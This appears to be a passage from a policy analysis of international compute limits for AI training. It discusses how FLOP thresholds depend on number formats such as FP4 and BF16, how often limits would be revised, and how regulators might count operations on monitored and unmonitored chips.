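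Governments could instead fix the weights and revise them on a schedule. Miotti proposes that countries review the limit at least once a year, and Casper and colleagues suggest quarterly or half-yearly updates of thresholds and accounting standards. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can change a FLOP limit immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

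Even 30 days is slow when 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform 10^24 16-bit operations in about three days. A yearly review would have been too slow for FP4, whose estimated value rose fourfold in about a year. Revisions also give companies something to lobby for. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting any condition for raising a limit, whatever the condition's purpose, and notes that accurate conditions tend to be hard to verify. Weights have the same problem, because anyone can look up the number of bits in a format, but measuring the format's effect on a model takes experiments that companies can dispute.

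If a regulator knows how long a chip ran but not in which format, it could assume the chip's highest peak, which is usually that of its shortest format. This prevents a developer from hiding operations by keeping the format secret, but it can greatly overstate the total. A Blackwell Ultra has a peak of 15,000 trillion operations per second in FP4. If a developer uses it in BF16 at 40% utilisation, it performs only 1,000 trillion, so the regulator would overstate the total 15-fold. For an H100 used the same way, the regulator would overstate the total only fivefold. This difference would give developers a reason to keep older chips.

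The regulator could let developers override the default with evidence of the format they used. Inspectors at a monitored site could check the code, but for chips elsewhere they would need tamper-resistant hardware, which Scher and colleagues expect to take another two to five years to develop.

The same caution could apply to the limit for unmonitored clusters. If the limit stayed at 15,840 trillion operations per second but was measured in each chip's fastest format, it would allow eight H100s instead of 16, or one Blackwell Ultra. Eight H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even in FP8 at full speed. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit may have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, but they already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.
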